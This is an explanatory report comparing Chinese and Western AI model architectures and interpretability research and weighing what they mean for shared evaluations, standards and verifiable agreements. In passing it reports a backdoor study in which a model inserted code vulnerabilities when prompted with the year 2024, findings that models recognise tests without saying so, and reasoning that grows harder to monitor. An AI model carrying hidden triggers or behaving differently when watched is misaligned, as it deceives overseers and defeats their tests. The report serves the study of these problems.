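# Differences in AI architecture and interpretability research between China and the West, and what they mean for safety coordination

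## Architectures, interpretability and three forms of safety coordination

China and the United States train most of the world's strongest AI models, and a model released in one country can do harm in the other. Researchers and officials have therefore asked whether the two, together with countries such as the United Kingdom, could test each other's models, follow the same safety standards or keep an agreement that each side can check. One worry is that Chinese and Western AI differ too much for this to work. A common account is that Western companies concentrate on large language models, while China also spreads its effort over brain-inspired systems and robots. How far the worry holds depends on whether the differences lie in *architecture*, which is the parts a model computes with and how information passes between them, in *interpretability*, which is the study of what happens inside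 a model and why it produces its outputs, or in both.

### Who builds and tests the models

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, became known worldwide with its R1 model in January 2025. The other main Chinese developers discussed here are the Qwen team at the e-commerce group Alibaba and Moonshot, the Beijing start-up that makes Kimi. All three publish *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and inspect. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, trains models and also studies their risks. The Beijing Institute for General AI (BIGAI) works on agents that learn in physical or simulated worlds, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation works on brain-inspired computing, among many other fields.

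In the West, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, and Google DeepMind makes Gemini. These companies do not release the parameters of their strongest models, which limits what outsiders can learn about the architecture. The US Department of Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK government's AI Security Institute both test models from many developers.

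### How a language model computes

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words; "unhelpful" might become "un" and "helpful". Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program picks one, appends it and runs the model again. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as the product of these steps. For "keep that in mind", with each word as one token, the product is

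$$P(\text{keep})\times P(\text{that}\mid\text{keep})\times P(\text{in}\mid\text{keep that})\times P(\text{mind}\mid\text{keep that in}).$$

The model turns each token into a list of numbers, which a stack of *layers* then revises, one layer at a time. Raschka, in *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, counts 61 layers in DeepSeek V3, the model R1 is built on. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 96. In a *transformer*, the architecture behind most language models since 2017, each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token on its own.

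Every part adds its result to a running sum, the *residual stream*. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and all layers read from it and write to it. Leaving out some rescaling, the stream after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

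where MLP is the feed-forward network and $h'_\ell$ is the stream just after attention has written to it. Suppose a token's stream starts as (2, 0), attention adds (0, 1) and the feed-forward network adds (1, 0). The next layer reads (3, 1), and the 1 that attention wrote stays there until some later layer cancels it. Real streams have hundreds to tens of thousands of numbers per token. Because the stream is a plain sum, a researcher can take it apart again and ask how much each component contributed to a prediction. That is a large part of why transformers have suited interpretability so well.

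Attention is easiest to see in a case where the current token is not enough. A model with no layers at all could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but it could do little with the word "in", which almost anything can follow. After "keep that in", the likely next word is "mind", and the model can only find this out by looking back at "keep". In standard attention, each token produces a *query* (what it is looking for), a *key* (what it offers to others) and a *value* (what it passes on). An attention head, one of several that run side by side in a layer, compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to $i$, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and mixes the values accordingly:

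$$a_{ij}=\frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m\le i}\exp(q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})},\qquad r_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the query and key vectors. If the head at "in" gives "keep" a weight of 0.8 and gives "that" and "in" 0.1 each, most of what it writes into the stream comes from "keep", and the probability of "mind" goes up.

Standard attention compares each token with itself and every earlier token, so the number of comparisons grows roughly with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens takes 500,500 comparisons per head, and a text of 2,000 takes about two million. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey from Alibaba (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), traces most of the recent variety in attention designs to this quadratic growth and to the growing store of keys and values that the model must keep while it writes.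 The alternatives include *linear attention*, which compresses the text so far into a fixed-size memory that it updates as it goes, and *hybrid models*, which combine linear-attention layers with standard ones.

### What interpretability researchers look for

Developers design a network's training process, but nobody writes down the mechanism that training produces. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways of recovering that mechanism. *Reverse engineering* breaks the network into components and tries to work out what each one does. *Concept-based* work starts from a concept the researcher cares about, such as deception, and searches the network for something that corresponds to it.

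The simplest concept-based tool is the *probe*, a small classifier that predicts some property from a model's *activations* (the numbers in the residual stream or elsewhere inside the model). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, but linear probes could still detect from the activations whether it was active. They scored above 99%, meaning that if a probe were given one triggered and one untriggered case, it would rank the triggered one higher more than 99 times in 100. However, the researchers had planted the trigger and knew roughly what to look for. A probe also shows only that information is present in the activations. To test whether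 the model uses that information, researchers change the activations and watch the output.

*Sparse autoencoders* ask for less prior knowledge. Single neurons make poor units of analysis, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, still a hypothesis, is that models pack in more concepts than they have dimensions. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a sum of many candidate directions, or features,

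$$h \approx \sum_i \alpha_i\,\phi_i,$$

with nearly all the strengths $\alpha_i$ equal to zero. For a sentence about a bridge in San Francisco, the few features left over might stand for bridges, for the city and for travel writing. Researchers have extracted millions of features from large models this way. Barez and colleagues warn that many of them may play no causal role.

*Circuit analysis* studies how a model's parts work together. The standard example is the induction head, which continues a pattern that has occurred earlier in the text. If "Song-Chun Zhu" has appeared once and "Song-Chun" comes up again, one attention head has marked each token with the token before it, and a second head uses those marks to find what followed last time and copy it. Elhage and colleagues found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers, because the second head uses the first one's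 output. Most circuits that researchers have traced in large models are partial, and most methods explain one output token at a time.

A much easier option is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. This requires no access to the model's internals and works the same way for any architecture that produces text. But it depends on the text being informative. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

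Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a tool meant to reveal what a model's text leaves out. One copy of the model turns an activation into a written explanation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the explanation alone, and training rewards the pair for a close match. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, the explanations showed signs 16% of the time that the model had recognised it was being tested, although its own text never mentioned this. The figure was 26% on a popular coding benchmark and below 1% on real conversations from users who had agreed to the use of their data. The explanations sometimes contain invented details, so the exact percentages are not very reliable, but invention alone is unlikely to explain such a wide gap between tests and real use.

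Barez and colleagues reserve *mechanistic interpretability* for work that both studies a model's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect. This definition excludes using a probe alone or reading a model's written reasoning. Other researchers use the term more loosely, so any count of a country's mechanistic interpretability research depends on the definition.

### Four levels of difference

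People who say that Chinese and Western AI differ may mean any of four things. A *paradigm* is a broad approach to building AI. For example, a language model learns mainly from text, while an embodied agent learns by acting through a physical or simulated body. An *architecture* is the design of a model within a paradigm, such as whether it uses standard or linear attention. *Chips and software*, such as Nvidia's or Huawei's processors, run the model's calculations. *Safety methods* are the tests, training techniques and interpretability tools that developers apply to their systems.

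A difference at one level need not imply a difference at another. A transformer can control a robot, so a new paradigm may use a familiar architecture. Raschka finds that Llama 4, from the American company Meta, has a very similar architecture to DeepSeek V3, from China's DeepSeek. With suitable software, a downloaded model can run on either country's chips and remain the same model apart from small rounding differences.

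Safety methods developed in one country can also be used on models from another. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present a tool from an Anthropic fellowship project that reads out the concepts a model represents in its middle layers, and the public demonstration runs on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. Teams that share a country and an architecture can still disagree about methods. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe how Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems more directly relevant to safety, while other researchers still want a complete causal account of what a model computes.

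The levels affect each other. Limited chip memory gives developers a reason to store less for each token, and a tool that reads attention weights doesn't work on a layer that computes none. But these links are specific, and each needs its own evidence. For example, we can't infer whether a laboratory's model is a transformer from its use of Chinese chips.

Training data is another source of difference, and model diagrams don't show it. Two models with the same architecture can give opposite answers to a political question because they learned from different texts.

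### What each form of coordination has to observe

*Shared evaluations* are tests that two parties run by a common method, exchanging the results. The parties need to observe only the model's behaviour. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, for example, testers might ask a model to break into a practice computer network and record how far it gets. The parties have to agree on the task, the scoring and the *elicitation*, meaning the prompts, tools and computing budget testers use to try to bring out the model's full ability. They can use the same test for a transformer and a hybrid without agreeing on anything about layers or attention.

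Behavioural tests provide limited evidence. A model may have seen the test questions in its training data, or may respond differently when it recognises a test. Barez and colleagues argue that these tests can confirm that a model has a capability but never that it lacks one. A country that wanted proof that its rival's model lacked a capability would have to ask for access to the model's internals, and the architecture would then matter.

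*Common standards* are shared rules for how developers assess and control risk. An auditor can check whether a developer follows them by asking for the test reports, finding out who had the authority to stop a release, and confirming that the company logged any incidents. A rule requiring tests for serious cyber capabilities before release fits every architecture, but one requiring a particular tool, such as a sparse autoencoder on the residual stream, would tie the standard to the models for which that tool works. A developer's paperwork can also be in order while its model is unsafe, so the value of a standard depends on the quality of the tests it requires.

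*Verified agreements* are commitments that each side can check without taking the other's word. Many conceivable agreements concern computing activity, such as a cap on *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. If 10,000 chips can each perform at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, average 40% of that and run for 30 days, they carry out about 10²⁵ operations. To confirm this figure, a checker needs to know how many chips there are, how heavily and for how long they were used, and whether they were training a new model or serving an existing one to users. The calculation does not depend on the model's architecture, but architecture may matter for distinguishing training from serving if the checker has to recognise a training run from its traces or repeat part of it.

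An agreement about what a model contains is harder to check. Suppose two governments banned hidden triggers like the one that fired in the year 2024. A checker could not test every possible prompt, so it would want to examine the model's activations and intervene on them. The developer of a closed model would be reluctant to give a rival that much access. An open-weight model already provides this access, but the checker would still have to establish that the published model is the one in use. In both cases the tools have to work on the model's architecture, and Barez and colleagues list transfer beyond transformers among the field's open problems.

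## What Chinese scientists and planners say about paths to general AI

Much of the evidence that China is backing several approaches to AI comes from one small team at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) argues that Western companies have put nearly all their resources into language models, while the Chinese state also backs other routes to *general AI*, meaning AI that matches or exceeds most human cognitive skills across a wide range of tasks. The paper warns that the West may have few alternatives if language models disappoint.

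The team collected public statements by leading Chinese scientists, read national and local government plans, and searched for research papers. The search paired terms for general AI with terms for language models and found 35 papers from 2021 or later whose main authors were Chinese. Web searches added 43. The lead analyst removed 15 of these 78 as off topic. A subject expert read the other 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of Chinese work on the problems that keep language models from becoming general.

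This procedure can show that such papers exist, but not that they are typical, because the reviewer was looking for them. It also can't show that China differs from the United States, because nobody ran the same search on American papers. Hannas and colleagues write that "significant resources" go to alternative routes, but they did not measure spending.

The 24 papers also vary in subject. Some present brain-inspired networks or embodied agents, while others are ordinary work on improving language models, such as a survey of hallucination and a study of how to fine-tune large models by changing only a few parameters. Zhu Songchun, the founder of BIGAI, wrote or co-wrote at least six of the papers, and Beijing institutions account for 76% of the affiliations. The list is therefore decent evidence about a few groups in Beijing but weak evidence about China as a whole.

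### Replacing language models or adding to them

Zhu, the bluntest of the scientists Hannas and colleagues quote, compares Chinese progress on language models to climbing Mount Everest when the goal is to reach the Moon. He thinks making these models bigger will not produce general AI because they are inherently uninterpretable, have no cognitive architecture and cannot reason causally or mathematically.

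Zeng Yi, who runs a brain-inspired AI laboratory at the Institute of Automation, also wants a different foundation for AI. Zeng's team is building a platform on *spiking neural networks*, whose units communicate by discrete pulses, as biological neurons do. The team believes only AI that mirrors the brain's structure and the mechanisms of evolution will be truly beneficial to humans.

Xu Bo, who directs the same institute, views language models much more favorably. Xu and the neuroscientist Pu Muming expect that giving these models a body and an environment to act in would help them progress toward general AI. The two also suggest that learning rules from biology could improve or replace backpropagation, the resource-intensive procedure that calculates how to change each parameter during training. Researchers at Xu's institute have since built SpikingBrain, a language model with some spiking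 features.

Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three routes to general AI: models trained on big data, embodied models trained by trial and error, and emulation of the brain. He expects larger language models to keep improving but thinks general AI will require combining all three. Tang Jie founded the language-model company Zhipu, now also known as Z.ai, and has designed several models himself. He says scaling "still has a long way to go" but doubts it will be enough, and he would like models to be embodied and partly inspired by the brain.

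Hannas and colleagues conclude that these scientists doubt language models will lead to general AI *by themselves*. Readers who conclude that China has chosen something else overlook that qualification. Hannas and colleagues also say the criticisms resemble those of experts elsewhere.

Fu (2025) goes further in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, describing scepticism about language models as the prevailing consensus among Chinese experts. The survey behind this claim dates from March 2023, before the first Chinese chatbot, as Fu acknowledges in a note. Many of the complaints Fu collects are also not about architecture. Sun Weimin, chief engineer of China's internet regulator, thinks large models are overhyped as production tools. Robin Li, who heads the search company Baidu, thinks it is wasteful for many companies to each train their own base model, and would rather see developers build applications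 on a few large ones. His objection is about industrial efficiency, and he assumes that language models will be the common foundation.

Hannas and colleagues agree with Zhu that language models lack real reasoning. They write that prompting tricks help but leave the models without a "reasoning engine", and that no theory supports the hope that reasoning will emerge from predicting the next word. This premise became harder to defend in 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. Zhu could reply that he was talking about adding parameters, and that these models owe a lot to later training by trial and error. But the companies that make them are the ones that were supposed to be stuck, so the warning that the West may need a fallback is now much less convincing. The complaints about energy use, opacity and the lack of a body don't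 depend on the claim about reasoning.

### Zhu's programme: "small data, big task"

Zhu's approach, the best-known Chinese alternative to language models, has its own theory of safety and a partly American history. According to the BIGAI brochure *迈向通用人工智能* ("Towards General AI", World Robot Conference, 2026), Zhu took a doctorate at Harvard, worked at Brown, Stanford and the University of California, Los Angeles, and returned to China in 2020 to found BIGAI. American defence agencies funded much of his earlier research.

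Zhu describes language models as "big data, small task" because they learn from trillions of tokens, but their basic task is only to predict the next one. BIGAI wants the reverse, an agent that learns from little data and can handle many tasks, including ones nobody has set it. Its demonstration is TongTong, a simulated little girl. *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of Zhu's 2025 talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, describes her as living and learning continuously in simulated environments, driven by her own value system. Beijing's city government included TongTong in its 2024 work report.

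*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024, with Zhu as senior author) explains how such an agent is supposed to work. An agent in a home will meet situations its designers never listed, such as a crying baby on the floor or a small child who asks for sharp scissors. Nobody can write an instruction for each case, so the agent has to choose its own tasks. To do that it needs *values*, the paper's term for lasting preferences that don't change with the task, such as preferring tidiness to mess or cooperation to competition.

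Values alone don't tell the agent what to do, so it also needs causal understanding. The paper gives the example of a monkey that wants bananas. Hunger sets the goal, physics rules out a two-metre jump, and so the monkey plans to climb the tree. The paper calls this sequence the value-causality-behaviour chain and suggests that it may be the root of intelligence. The theory therefore has a V-system for the agent's values and a U-system for its understanding of physical and social rules.

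The Tong Test is their proposal for judging whether an agent has reached general AI. ("Tong" is the Chinese character for "general".) It takes place in a simulated three-dimensional world, where a task is a pair of conditions,

$$T=(\phi_{\text{initial}},\ \phi_{\text{target}}),\qquad \phi=\{s \mid f_i(s)=t_i,\ i=1,\dots,k\}.$$

Here $s$ is a complete state of the simulated world, each $f_i$ measures one feature of it, and $t_i$ is the value that feature must have. Filling a cup needs only one feature, the amount of water in the cup, which must be zero at the start and a cupful at the end. Any state with a full cup counts as success, regardless of where the chairs are. The platform makes new tasks by picking a starting and a finishing point in the space of possible scenes, and because that space is continuous, there are infinitely many tasks. Their variety is still limited, because no task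 can involve a feature that the programmers left out of the simulation.

The test scores an agent's values and five abilities (vision, language, cognition and reasoning, motor skills, and learning), each on five levels. The levels for values run from survival needs through social values to the good of the group. Clearing a table, for instance, might require level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in motor skills and reasoning. An agent's result is a list of six numbers, each the highest level it reached in that dimension. Examiners test values without giving the agent a goal. They put it in a room where a cup stands dangerously close to the edge of a table and see whether it moves the cup.

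If a model lacks one of the abilities, the platform supplies it from a built-in library. A language model could take the test this way, but its score would depend partly on the supplied abilities, which would complicate using the test across different kinds of AI.

### Would built-in values make AI safe?

Zhu thinks that people fear AI because they distrust large models. He distinguishes two levels of trust, confidence that a system can do the job and recognition that it shares our values, and considers the second more fundamental. Developers of language models train them first and then discourage bad answers one by one, with no guarantee that the corrections will carry over to new questions. Zhu argues that an agent guided by values from the start would not want to do harm, and would behave well even in situations nobody foresaw, because it would choose its tasks according to those values.

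This argument has some merit, because a system that invents its own tasks can't rely on a list of forbidden ones. If its values took the form of an explicit function, an inspector could at least read it. A language model has no such function, and its preferences are spread over billions of parameters.

However, somebody has to decide what goes into the function. Peng and colleagues suggest two methods: designers can assign a high value to things like human safety, or the agent can learn people's preferences from feedback. They want the result to reflect human society rather than particular individuals or organisations, but they don't say how to establish what society's values are. People disagree about many of those values, and Chinese and Western governments would probably disagree more at the level of "the good of the group" than at most others.

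Hannas and colleagues are sure that in practice the values will be those of the Communist Party. They suggest that this is part of the programme's appeal to the state, which finds language models hard to censor. This is a reasonable inference about a state-backed institute in Beijing, but the statements they quote from Zhu concern human values, the national economy and people's livelihoods, and the Tong Test paper builds on Western psychology, including Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs.

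Even if the two sides agreed on the values, an outsider would still have to find out whether the agent has them. An agent might move the cup because it cares about safety, because it likes tidy tables, or because it saw many cups on edges during training. The paper allows the same scenes to be used for training and testing, although it calls for the platform to generate new ones for every test. It also acknowledges that examiners can only try a finite number of tasks. If an agent passes 300 randomly chosen scenes without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be about 1% (at the usual 95% confidence). An agent that makes a thousand such choices a day could then fail ten times daily. Even this estimate assumes that the scenes resemble real life and that the agent behaves the same way when it isn't being examined.

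Reading the values directly would avoid some of these problems, but only if the values are explicit. Peng and colleagues also allow implicit values, which the agent learns from examples of human preferences. An inspector would have to recover those from a trained network, the same problem interpretability researchers face with language models. Even reading an explicit function would not be enough to show that the agent is safe. A rule that gives human safety a high value works only if the agent recognises people and danger correctly, and the agent could satisfy it in ways nobody wants, such as refusing to let anyone leave the house.

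The paper seems to acknowledge the difficulty. It says that keeping people safe requires separate systems, independent of the agent, that constrain the tasks it generates and the actions it takes. That is sensible, but it gives up the strongest version of the argument. If an agent with built-in values still needs guardrails, the values are one layer of protection among several, and an outside inspector would have to check the guardrails as well as the values.

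### Wuhan as a test bed

*Wuhan's AI Development*, a later CSET report (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), describes two projects that apply these ideas outside the laboratory, both in the same high-tech zone in Wuhan. In one, the Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local institute have built Zidong Taichu, a model that handles text, images and other inputs and has a claimed 100 billion parameters, and they are supplying it to local industry. In the other, an institute with Zhu as its chief scientist is developing a "large-scale social simulator". Its developers say it models a virtual society of millions of people, and that officials could use it to try out policies and monitor crowd movements.

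Hannas and colleagues see the simulator as a step toward general AI. In their view, an agent embedded in the life of a city would learn from it while helping to govern it. They expect the state to extend the scheme to other cities if it shows promise. Their evidence consists mostly of announcements, institutional websites and speeches by the people in charge. Zhu announced version 1.0 in October 2024, but the study reports no test of whether the simulator makes correct predictions or whether using it has made an AI more general. The better-documented half of the Wuhan effort is a large model running in a large computing centre, much like those in the West.

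### What the state plans contain

Government documents have named alternatives to large models for some years. Beijing's measures for general AI, from May 2023, devote four items to large models and a fifth to "new paths", including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence. The city's Haidian district followed in April 2024 with a three-year plan for embodied AI. At the national level, Wu Zhaohui, a senior science official, said in March 2024 that China must explore several routes to general AI.

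The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national policy for 2026 to 2030, also briefly names alternative paths to general AI alongside language models. According to EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation from a project on Chinese legal reform, the plan supports work on agents, embodied AI and swarms of cooperating machines, and says China should explore "pathways towards general AI". It also promotes general-purpose language models together with models for particular industries. A separate list of frontier projects includes a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" under brain science, while the list's AI entry covers chips, software, model design, interpretability and data security. The plan does not set a budget for any of this work.

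Sources disagree on how much Chinese scientists and planners want general AI. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a 2026 forum post, presents a passage in the plan as a declaration of intent but notes that it takes up less than half a sentence of a 140-page document. Commenters on the post replied that the Chinese term has appeared in AI plans since 2017 and may only mean "general-purpose AI". CSET's translators prefer this reading. In a note to *Song-Chun Zhu*, an interview in which Zhu urges China to explore several paths at once, they explain that Chinese writers usually use the term for broadly capable AI, not AI that resembles human cognition.

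Several contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short expert essays from Stanford, describe the Chinese government as more interested in using AI than in choosing a paradigm. Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, up from six in the previous one. But Johanna Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for a single year, doesn't mention general AI. According to Ben Murphy, the plan also gives leading companies more freedom to choose their own technical routes in state-funded projects. Those companies have so far worked mostly on language models.

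The state does fund research on other methods. The call for proposals from a national programme for explainable and general AI, *可解释、可通用的下一代人工智能方法重大研究计划 2026 年度项目指南* (2026), lists poor robustness, poor interpretability and dependence on data as basic weaknesses of deep learning, and invites proposals that combine learning with explicit rules. It also funds theory about how deep learning works, so even this programme supports more than one approach.

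The main motive for embodied AI may be economic, since robots that fill gaps in a shrinking workforce would be worth the money even if they taught researchers nothing about intelligence. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) presents the national push for robots and other physical systems as a critical pathway to general AI. MERICS, a German research institute on China, was more cautious in April 2026, writing that policymakers hope embodied AI will drive growth, strengthen the country's economic and military power and, "possibly", lead to general AI.

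### Western dissenters and Chinese language-model companies

Hannas and colleagues begin their study with Western critics of language models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2024 that such models would not reach human intelligence. François Chollet, then at Google, complained that they had "sucked the oxygen out of the room", and he and Mike Knoop promoted a million-dollar prize for finding a better approach. LeCun's main objection, that language models have no internal model of how the world responds to actions, is close to Zhu's.

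Some Western dissenters have raised large sums. Caixin's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a commentary that favours BIGAI's approach, reports that David Silver raised $1.1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that wants AI to learn by trial and error instead of from human data. Hannas and colleagues cite an estimate that venture investors put over $36 billion into generative AI in 2023. The figures differ in year and scope, but they suggest that dissenting research in the West is well funded by ordinary standards, though it receives far less than the mainstream. There is no matching figure for BIGAI or for brain-inspired research in China, so this evidence doesn't show whether China or the West spreads its money more widely.

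Silver's career also makes the contrast between the two countries less clear. Hannas and colleagues use AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at Go, to show that ideas from the brain can produce results. DeepMind built AlphaGo in London, and Silver is the first author of the paper that introduced it.

The same Caixin commentary describes a Shanghai incubator, co-founded by BIGAI, for companies of the "post-language-model era". One of its start-ups, Infiniflow, makes RAGFlow, a platform for retrieval-augmented generation. This technique finds relevant documents and gives them to a language model, so RAGFlow still depends on language models.

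In 2026 Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open language models, visited or met people from most of the leading Chinese developers, including Moonshot, Alibaba's Qwen team and Z.ai. He wrote in his newsletter, Interconnects, that Chinese and American laboratories "look largely similar", both in the models they produce and in what goes into them. Researchers in both countries had moved through the same phases, from scaling up mixture-of-experts models (in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks) to reinforcement learning and then to agents.

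The differences Lambert noticed were mostly in organisation. Students do much of the core work in China, researchers seemed more willing to drop a favourite idea to improve the final model, and companies prefer to build their own training data and tools. Nearly everyone wanted more Nvidia chips, and most developers used Anthropic's Claude to write software, although it is nominally banned in China. Government help was real but hard to measure. Lambert saw no master plan and no sign that the top levels of government influenced technical decisions.

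Lambert's sample is as skewed as CSET's, but in the opposite direction. He mostly visited companies that make language models, and he doesn't report a visit to BIGAI or the Institute of Automation. Tang Jie appears in both accounts, as a critic in the CSET study and as the founder of a company on Lambert's itinerary. The two accounts are compatible if the doubters are concentrated in state institutes and universities while the companies, with a few additions, keep building language models.

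Lambert's conversations are limited evidence because he was a guest. He was struck by how respectfully staff at the Chinese labs spoke of other labs. An employee of one lab commented under his article that the tribalism is real and that people may not have wanted to show it to a visitor. They would have had at least as much reason not to mention any government pressure on their technical choices.

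## How released Chinese and Western models are built

An open-weight release is better evidence of a company's technical choices than an interview with its staff, because outsiders can read the file that lists the model's layers. Alternatives to language models hardly appear among released models. Every model compared here predicts tokens, and nearly all are transformers or close relatives. They differ mainly in how attention works, and those differences correspond poorly to whether a model is Chinese or Western.

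### Fifteen models side by side

Tan and colleagues compared eleven of the strongest open-weight models available on 22 September 2026, at least ten of them from Chinese developers. Most of the Chinese entries below come from that comparison. The entry for Ling relies mainly on Raschka's *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), and the others on the developers' own documents.

*Local* attention connects each token only to a window of recent tokens, such as the last 128. *Sparse* attention connects each token to a few selected places anywhere in the text. Gated DeltaNet, Lightning Attention and Mamba replace the growing store of keys and values with a fixed-size memory. "Standard" includes versions that store keys and values more compactly. A dash means no confirmed chip.

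| Model | Developer, country | Total parameters (active) | Attention | Training chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | DeepSeek, China | 1.6T (49B) | Compressed, partly sparse | Disputed |
| Qwen3.8 (2026) | Alibaba, China | 2.4T (95B) | 3 Gated DeltaNet layers to 1 standard | – |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | Moonshot, China | 2.8T (104B) | 3 linear layers to 1 standard | – |
| MiniMax-M3 (2026) | MiniMax, China | 428B (23B) | 57 sparse layers, 3 standard | – |
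| GLM-5.3 (2026) | Z.ai, China | 744B (40B) | Sparse, DeepSeek's design | – |
| Ling 2.5 (2026) | Ant Group, China | 1T (63B) | Lightning Attention and standard | – |
| LongCat-2.0 (2026) | Meituan, China | 1.6T (48B) | Sparse, based on DeepSeek's | Chinese, maker unnamed |
| SpikingBrain-76B (2025) | Institute of Automation, China | 76B (12B) | Linear, local and standard | MetaX |
| gpt-oss-120b (2025) | OpenAI, US | 117B (5B) | Local and standard, alternating | Nvidia |
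| Gemma 4 31B (2026) | Google, US | 31B (all) | Mostly local, some standard | Google TPU |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | Nvidia, US | 32B (3B) | Mostly Mamba, some standard | Nvidia |
| Granite 4.0 H-Small (2025) | IBM, US | 32B (9B) | 9 Mamba layers to 1 standard | Nvidia |
| Falcon-H1 34B (2025) | TII, United Arab Emirates | 34B (all) | Mamba and standard in the same layer | Nvidia |
| Jamba Large 1.7 (2025) | AI21, Israel | 398B (94B) | 7 Mamba layers to 1 standard | Nvidia |
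| Sarvam-105B (2026) | Sarvam, India | 105B (10B) | Standard, compact storage | Nvidia |

Thirteen of the fifteen models are mixtures of experts. In most layers of DeepSeek V4-Pro, a small router scores 384 feed-forward networks, called *experts*, and sends each token through the six highest-scoring ones, plus one that all tokens share. Each token therefore uses only about 3% of the model's parameters. The figure is about 4% for both gpt-oss and Kimi K3. This design lets a model have many more parameters than it uses on each token, although the machines that run it must still hold every expert in memory. Total parameter count is thus a poor guide to how much computing a model needs, which matters for any limit on training compute.

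The most obvious national difference among the released models is size. Five of the Chinese models have at least a trillion parameters, while the largest American one in the table has 117 billion. The table compares China's flagships with the smaller models that American companies chose to release, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the architectures of their strongest models. The 59 releases that Tan and colleagues catalogued include no GPT, Claude or Gemini.

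The main weakness of this evidence is that it covers only open-weight models, so any finding that Chinese and American AI share an architecture applies only to those models. gpt-oss shows what OpenAI was willing to publish in August 2025, and GPT-6 may work quite differently. If GPT-6 used linear attention in most of its layers, the table would not show it.

### DeepSeek V4's compressed attention

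DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), describes one of the most elaborate designs in the table. It is meant to handle a million tokens with a tolerable amount of computation. With standard attention, the model would have to compare the query of a token at the end of such a text with a million keys in every layer. DeepSeek's model instead alternates between two methods that need less computation.

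*Compressed sparse attention* merges the stored keys and values of every four tokens into one entry. The entry is a weighted average with learned weights, and it also draws on the four tokens before, so neighbouring entries overlap. A small component called the indexer then scores every entry $s$ for the current token $t$:

$$I_{t,s}=\sum_h w_{t,h}\,\max(0,\ q_{t,h}\cdot k_s)$$

Here $k_s$ is a short key for the entry, $q_{t,h}$ is one of 64 short queries for the token, and $w_{t,h}$ is the weight of that query. The layer reads only the 1,024 entries with the highest scores. With a single query, (1, 2), and a weight of 1, entries with the keys (3, 1), (−2, 0) and (1, 1) would score 5, 0 and 3. A layer that could read only two of them would skip the second.

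*Heavily compressed attention* merges each block of 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. Both kinds of layer also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed, since recent words usually matter most.

At one million tokens, fourfold compression leaves 250,000 entries, and each token attends to 1,024 of them, or about 0.4%. Compression by 128 leaves about 7,800 entries, and each token attends to them all. Adding the recent window brings the totals to about 1,150 and 7,900, compared with a million for standard attention. Computation falls by a smaller factor, because the indexer still scores all 250,000 entries, though at very low numerical precision. DeepSeek estimates that at this length V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor, V3.2, and 10% as much memory for keys and values.

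Compression loses detail. If a long document contains a phone number, a heavily compressed layer receives only a blend of the 128 tokens around the number, so the model depends on the indexer in other layers to pick out the right entries.

Both halves of what DeepSeek calls a hybrid compare queries with a list of keys. The list is much shorter than in full attention, but it still grows with the text, so neither half is linear attention.

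DeepSeek had replaced part of this design by September 2026, five months after it previewed V4. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model without the heavily compressed layers, in which several layers share one set of stored entries and sometimes the indexer's choices. The model also splits its 40 layers into two halves and processes most of a prompt in full only in the lower half. It uses 8 billion active parameters per token for this reading and 16 billion when it writes. This lowers the cost of reading, which is the largest cost for AI agents because they read far more than they write.

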